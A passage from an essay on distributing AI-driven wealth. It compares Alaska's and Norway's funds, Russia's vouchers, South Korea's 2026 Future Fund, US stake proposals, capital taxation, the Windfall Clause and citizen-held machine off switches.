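But a state fund can give citizens more influence over a company than individual shares can. Suppose 300 million citizens together own 30 per cent of an AI company. If each holds shares individually, hardly anyone will study the ballot. A state fund with the same 30 per cent would vote as a bloc and might win most contested votes. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund could give citizens more control over companies in this way.

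They also give reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of leaving people to buy shares with a basic income. One is that many people would save too little because they trusted the next payment to arrive. Another is that widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few powerful owners, but one person's purchase would add almost nothing to that protection, so individuals have little reason to pay for it. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and can buy into private companies that are closed to them.

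### Alaska's dividend

Since 1976, Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in its Permanent Fund, now worth $91 billion. The fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, according to Fortune (2026). The highest dividend was more than $3,200, in 2022, and the 2026 dividend is $1,200.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, reducing the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. One serving state senator and two former ones sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend depends on yearly budget decisions, like other state spending. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won office in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature has not resumed paying the full amount under the old formula.

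Alaska has no state income tax, and introducing one was the main alternative to cutting the dividend. A $1,000 cut takes 5 per cent of a $20,000 income but 0.1 per cent of a $1 million income. An income tax could have taken far more from the person with the higher income. The fund now holds about $123,000 per resident, so a 5 per cent return would be over $6,000 each. The dividend is about a fifth of that, and the fund's other earnings help pay for the state budget.

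An equal cash dividend like Alaska's can last for more than forty years and still shrink as soon as the government wants the money for something else. But Alaskans have never had to live on their dividend, and voters might defend a $25,000 payment much more fiercely than a $2,000 one. A $25,000 payment would also be the largest item in the budget, though, and the first place a government would look for savings.

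### Norway's fund

Norway's fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. The government's rule is to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, the return it expects after inflation. That money, about $11,700 per citizen, goes into the state budget, so citizens receive services and lower taxes instead of cheques. The rule comes from a 2001 political agreement that a later parliament could abandon, but successive governments have largely kept to it, which is why the fund keeps growing.

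Norway's sovereign wealth fund can vote as a shareholder but seldom decides the outcome. In 2025 it held about 1.1 per cent of Tesla and voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75 per cent of the votes were in favour. The fund invests only abroad, so it also depends on foreign governments. In August 2025 it excluded the American company Caterpillar because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property, and the US State Department objected. That November, Norway's parliament suspended such exclusions while it reviewed the rules. Ministers feared that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

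Norway shows that a democracy can save an oil windfall for decades and share it fairly evenly, but not that a country could do the same with AI profits. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78 per cent because the oil lies under its own seabed and the companies cannot take it elsewhere, whereas a data centre's owner can build the next one in another country.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia tried to make its whole population owners within two years. From October 1992 the government offered every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and about 144 million people collected one. They could exchange it for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. By mid-1994 the state had privatised some 15,000 companies this way.

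Prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most people's savings. Many families needed money and had little use for shares that paid no dividend, so they sold their vouchers for cash. Others gave them to funds that collapsed or disappeared. Employees at first held most of the shares in many companies, but their managers bought them out cheaply. Managers also kept the lists of shareholders, and in 1994 an aluminium smelter in Krasnoyarsk deleted an outside investor's 20 per cent stake from its list.

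The government handled the most valuable oil and metals companies differently. In 1995 it gave a few bankers large stakes in them in return for loans that it never repaid. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky reported in 2005 that 22 private owners controlled about 40 per cent of sales in the industries they surveyed.

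Equal claims can thus become very unequal when poor people can sell them and courts do not protect small shareholders. But the vouchers alone did not create Russia's richest owners, because the state had kept the stakes that backed the loans. People would also be much less tempted to sell a share that paid $5,000 a year in a profitable AI company than a share in a failing steelworks.

Even if only a tenth of the remaining small holders sold all their shares each year, 35 per cent would still own shares after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. A ban on selling would prevent this. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult coupons that could buy shares but could not be exchanged for money. The coupons would return to the state when the holder died. Holders would keep their income for life but could not sell their shares to pay for an operation, for example. The state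 would also have to stop lenders from giving holders cash in return for their future dividends.

### What governments enacted and proposed in 2026

South Korea earns most of its AI money by making memory chips. On 2 December 2026 its parliament passed a budget that creates a Future Fund for the extra tax revenue. The fund is expected to start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion, or $2,900 per resident), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

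Nobody will receive a direct payment from South Korea's fund. The government planned to spend the money on large AI and chip projects and on helping young people find housing and work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. The opposition wanted to repay government debt instead. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the final deal lets the government change up to 20 per cent of the fund's spending without asking parliament, down from the 30 per cent it had sought. Any surplus may go towards redeeming government bonds. Much of the money may therefore return to the industry it came from. By contrast, Norway invests abroad, so its fund would survive the end of its oil. South Korea's fund would have less to fall back on if AGI companies learned to make their own chips.

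In a post in May, the South Korean president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a "citizen dividend" paid from rising revenue without a new tax, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Presidential office floats nationwide AI dividend* (2026). El Financiero's *¿Corea del Sur creará su ‘Pensión del Bienestar?* (2026) reports that the Korean stock market then lost more than $300 billion in about 90 minutes before recovering. Share prices had risen by almost 86 per cent since January and some investors had misread the post, so the fall is weak evidence of how they would react to an actual dividend.

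Kim Min-seok, who leads South Korea's ruling party, revived the idea of a public dividend two days before the budget passed, but it remains a proposal. He cited central-bank estimates that companies would receive 328 trillion won of the 576 trillion in extra value from the year's chip boom, and households 41 trillion (The Korea Times, *DPK leader floats distributing 'public dividends' using excess tax revenue*, 2026).

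American proposals are larger, but none is law. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would take half of the shares of large AI companies and pay out 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) cites estimates of $7 trillion for the fund and about $1,000 a person for the annual payment. Seven commissioners would oversee the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* says that the government would also gain votes and board seats, and that companies might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

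Altman has suggested a smaller version, in which leading AI companies would each give the government 5 per cent of their shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these stakes at about $800 billion. They object that Altman's fund would sell its shares and run out, whereas Norway's sovereign wealth fund replenishes itself. President Trump has also talked about giving the public a share of AI companies, but no details of his discussions with the companies were public by July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*. His government already owns shares in several companies, including an $8.9 billion stake in the chip maker Intel.

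| Scheme | Assets per person | Yearly benefit per person | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend | $123,000 | $1,200 in cash | In force since 1982 |
| Norway's fund | $390,000 | About $11,700 in the state budget | In force |
| American child accounts | $1,000 at birth | None before adulthood | In force for births from 2025 to 2028 |
| South Korea's Future Fund | $2,900 | Public projects | Enacted, to start in 2027 |
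| South Korean public dividend | None | Not set | Proposed |
| Sanders's fund | About $20,600 | About $1,000 in cash | Bill before Congress |
| Altman's 5 per cent stakes | About $2,400 | About $120, if the fund kept its shares and paid out 5 per cent | Proposed |

A half stake in the large American AI companies would pay each American about $1,000, compared with the tenant's $25,000 wage. The companies would have to become about 24 times as valuable before Sanders's fund could replace that wage. Shares are a good hedge because they pay most if AI companies take over most of the economy and little if people keep their jobs.

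The main objection to state ownership is that it gives the government a stake in the companies it is supposed to regulate. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns that Sanders's bill would reach any AI or robotics firm with receipts above $200 million, well beyond the industry leaders. It also warns that a government with shares in the dominant companies could protect them from new rivals, leaving consumers and businesses with fewer new products.

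The danger to democracy seems more serious. The commission would hold half of the shares in every leading AI company. A president who controlled the commissioners would control most of the country's AGI without breaking any law. Giving the commission non-voting shares would avoid this, but the founders would keep the power that a property-owning democracy is meant to spread. Congress could instead divide the shares among several funds with separately elected boards, so that nobody could direct them all. That would cost more to run, and turnout in the board elections might be low.

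### Taxing capital that can leave

All of these schemes except philanthropy need the state to obtain money or assets from owners, who may be able to move them abroad. Suppose machines earn 20 per cent a year everywhere, and one country starts to tax that income at 30 per cent. Investors there keep only 14 per cent, so they invest elsewhere.

As long as machines need workers, the outflow of capital stops by itself, because each remaining machine earns more when there are fewer machines per worker. Once the return reaches 28.6 per cent, investors keep 20 per cent after tax and have no reason to move more capital abroad. If income per person is the cube root of capital, as in the earlier example of a rich country and a poor one, this happens after 41 per cent of the capital has left. If machines need no workers, the return on the remaining machines does not rise, so investors gain by putting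 every new machine abroad.

Trammell and Patel think capital's mobility is probably the main reason governments already tax it more lightly than wages. They expect full automation to make it more mobile, because robot factories could run in empty regions without trained workers. Some might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system.

A country's one good defence is to tax its residents on whatever they own anywhere in the world. People care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. The United States even taxes citizens who live abroad. In 2010 it threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American clients, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The founder in California could still renounce her citizenship, but the government can tax her gains when she does. A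 large, pleasant country could probably keep taxing its resident owners for a long time. Malawi has few rich residents to tax and could not make foreign banks report them.

Capital could not escape a tax that every country collected. Trammell and Patel argue that the tax would have to be progressive, with higher rates on larger fortunes, because under a flat tax the richest would keep pulling ahead. If two investors earn 20 and 15 per cent a year and reinvest everything, a yearly tax of 2 per cent of wealth on both would not slow the growth in the ratio of their wealth. An extra yearly tax of about 4.2 per cent on the first investor's wealth would keep that ratio constant. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, goes further and proposes a limit on the share of the world's wealth that any person or small group may hold.

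Any country that stayed out of such an agreement would attract everyone else's capital. Governments can now punish a tax haven with little harm to themselves because its economy is small. Trammell and Patel warn that after full automation, a haven could grow large enough to threaten the countries that tried to punish it. They hope that AI might make cheating easier to detect and promises easier to enforce.

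Countries already struggle to agree on how to tax large companies and the very rich. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies. In January 2026 they exempted American-based groups from its main rules, after the United States threatened to retaliate. In 2024 the economist Gabriel Zucman proposed a yearly tax of at least 2 per cent on the wealth of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires, and estimated that it would raise up to $250 billion. Divided among everyone on Earth, that would be up to about $30 each. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to cooperate on taxing the very rich but adopted no tax.

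### What a capital tax costs in growth

Even a tax that nobody could escape would reduce saving, which would slow growth more than it does today. While labour limits production, saving less makes a country poorer but has little effect on its long-run growth. But saving determines how fast the economy grows once machines can build more machines.

In the example where machines need no workers, owners save 23.2 per cent of their income, 5 per cent of capital wears out each year and the economy grows by 18.2 per cent a year. If a tax transfers 30 per cent of the owners' income to people who spend it all, and the owners save the same fraction of what is left, growth falls to 11.2 per cent a year. After 25 years the economy is 14 times its original size instead of 65 times.

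Non-owners still gain from the 30 per cent tax, since they would otherwise receive nothing. But a 5 per cent tax would leave growth at 17 per cent, and after about 35 years it would pay them more each year. The growth objection is therefore a good argument for modest rates and for giving people shares whose returns they partly reinvest, but it doesn't justify leaving anyone without an income in the meantime.

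Trammell and Patel also consider taxes that do less damage:

- A flat tax on spending does not discourage saving, but it allows capital to become ever more concentrated. A tax that rose with spending would work better, though rich people might delay their spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.
- A tax on large inheritances probably discourages saving less than a tax on living owners, because people tend to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own.
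- Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of income.

In a country with an average income of $1.28 million, five per cent of national income would provide $64,000 a person. A government could therefore prevent poverty even if owners were free to move every machine abroad, as long as enough machines stayed in the country. To limit the largest fortunes, it would also have to tax the machines.

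### Schemes that cross borders

None of the national schemes would pay the farmer in Malawi. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a contract that would. Under their Windfall Clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output. It owes 1 per cent of the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

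World output is about $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at profits of $120 billion, or 0.1 per cent of that. El Financiero reports a forecast that the chip maker Samsung will make an operating profit of $220 billion in 2026. If Samsung had signed and made that much, it would owe $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each person on Earth. A company that made a profit of $3.6 trillion, or 3 per cent of world output, would owe about $490 billion, or roughly $60 per person.

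Under the clause, companies would make the promise early, while they think such profits are unlikely and expect it to cost them little. In return they might gain public goodwill and reduce the risk of harsher rules later. A signed contract would bind a company more firmly than a charitable intention. But its executives could move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, and its government could tax the money first or forbid the payment. No leading AI company is known to have signed. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose, but OpenAI ended it before returns reached the limit.

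Governments could also share AI's benefits directly. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Of the resources, computing power located inside an excluded country would do the most for its independence. Countries where AI is concentrated are likely to resist sharing it, because the recipient could use it for weapons or pass it to a rival.

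A host might agree if it wanted something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. In a similar bargain over AI, a host could offer access to countries that agreed not to build dangerous systems. Malawi would probably gain little from this, because it could not build such systems and so would have nothing to give up in exchange.

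Covid-19 vaccines were a recent test of whether countries share something scarce. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries had already bought most of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports during its own outbreak. COVAX didn't deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. Countries that host AGI might share it more readily, because running another copy for a foreign hospital takes less away from patients at home than giving up a vaccine dose. But they would still have to share computing power, which they might use for themselves first.

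Rich countries have never given away much of their income. In 1970 the United Nations set them a foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, and in 2024 they gave 0.33 per cent on average. But even a small share of a huge income could greatly raise incomes in poor countries. If average income in the United States were $1.28 million a year and the country gave 0.33 per cent of its total income to 4 billion people in excluded countries, each would receive about $360 a year. That is more than half of what Malawi now produces per person.

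Malawians could not vote to keep this money coming. A gift of shares would be somewhat safer than yearly aid, because the host country would have to tax or seize shares it had already given. A national fund could hold the shares for the farmer, as Norway's does for Norwegians. But the fund, like the investor in Lagos, could still lose most of its dividends to the host country's taxes.

### Whether off switches would be safe, or work

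Trammell and Patel compare leverage to physical fitness. Work once kept people fit without their trying, and now they go to the gym. Similarly, people whose work no longer gives them leverage might arrange another source of it. Off switches are the most direct way to do this, but Trammell and Ho warn that installing them in critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous if done badly.

If 300 million people each held a shutdown switch and one in a million used it maliciously each year, there would be 300 attacks a year. Hardly anyone would notice if each switch stopped one robot, but if each could stop a power station, hospitals would lose electricity almost every day. Engineers could require many holders, such as a fifth of the people in a region, to act together before anything large shut down. But a hacker or a foreign army that found a flaw in the system might trigger every switch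 at once.

Small switches are safer but give people less leverage. If citizens switched off a tenth of all the machines in an economy growing by 18 per cent a year, the owners of the rest could make up the loss in less than eight months by building more. At 3 per cent growth, this would take about three and a half years. Meanwhile, the citizens would lose the income from their own machines. Switches therefore give the most leverage when they control things that owners cannot quickly replace, such as power stations, but these are also the most dangerous things to switch off.

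New machines would need switches too. If the number of machines grew by 18 per cent a year, more than half would be less than about four years old, so a company that secretly left switches out of its new machines could soon be running mostly machines that citizens couldn't stop. Inspectors would have to check each factory. The government that employed them might also keep a way to override the switches in emergencies, and citizens could then stop the machines only when the government let them.
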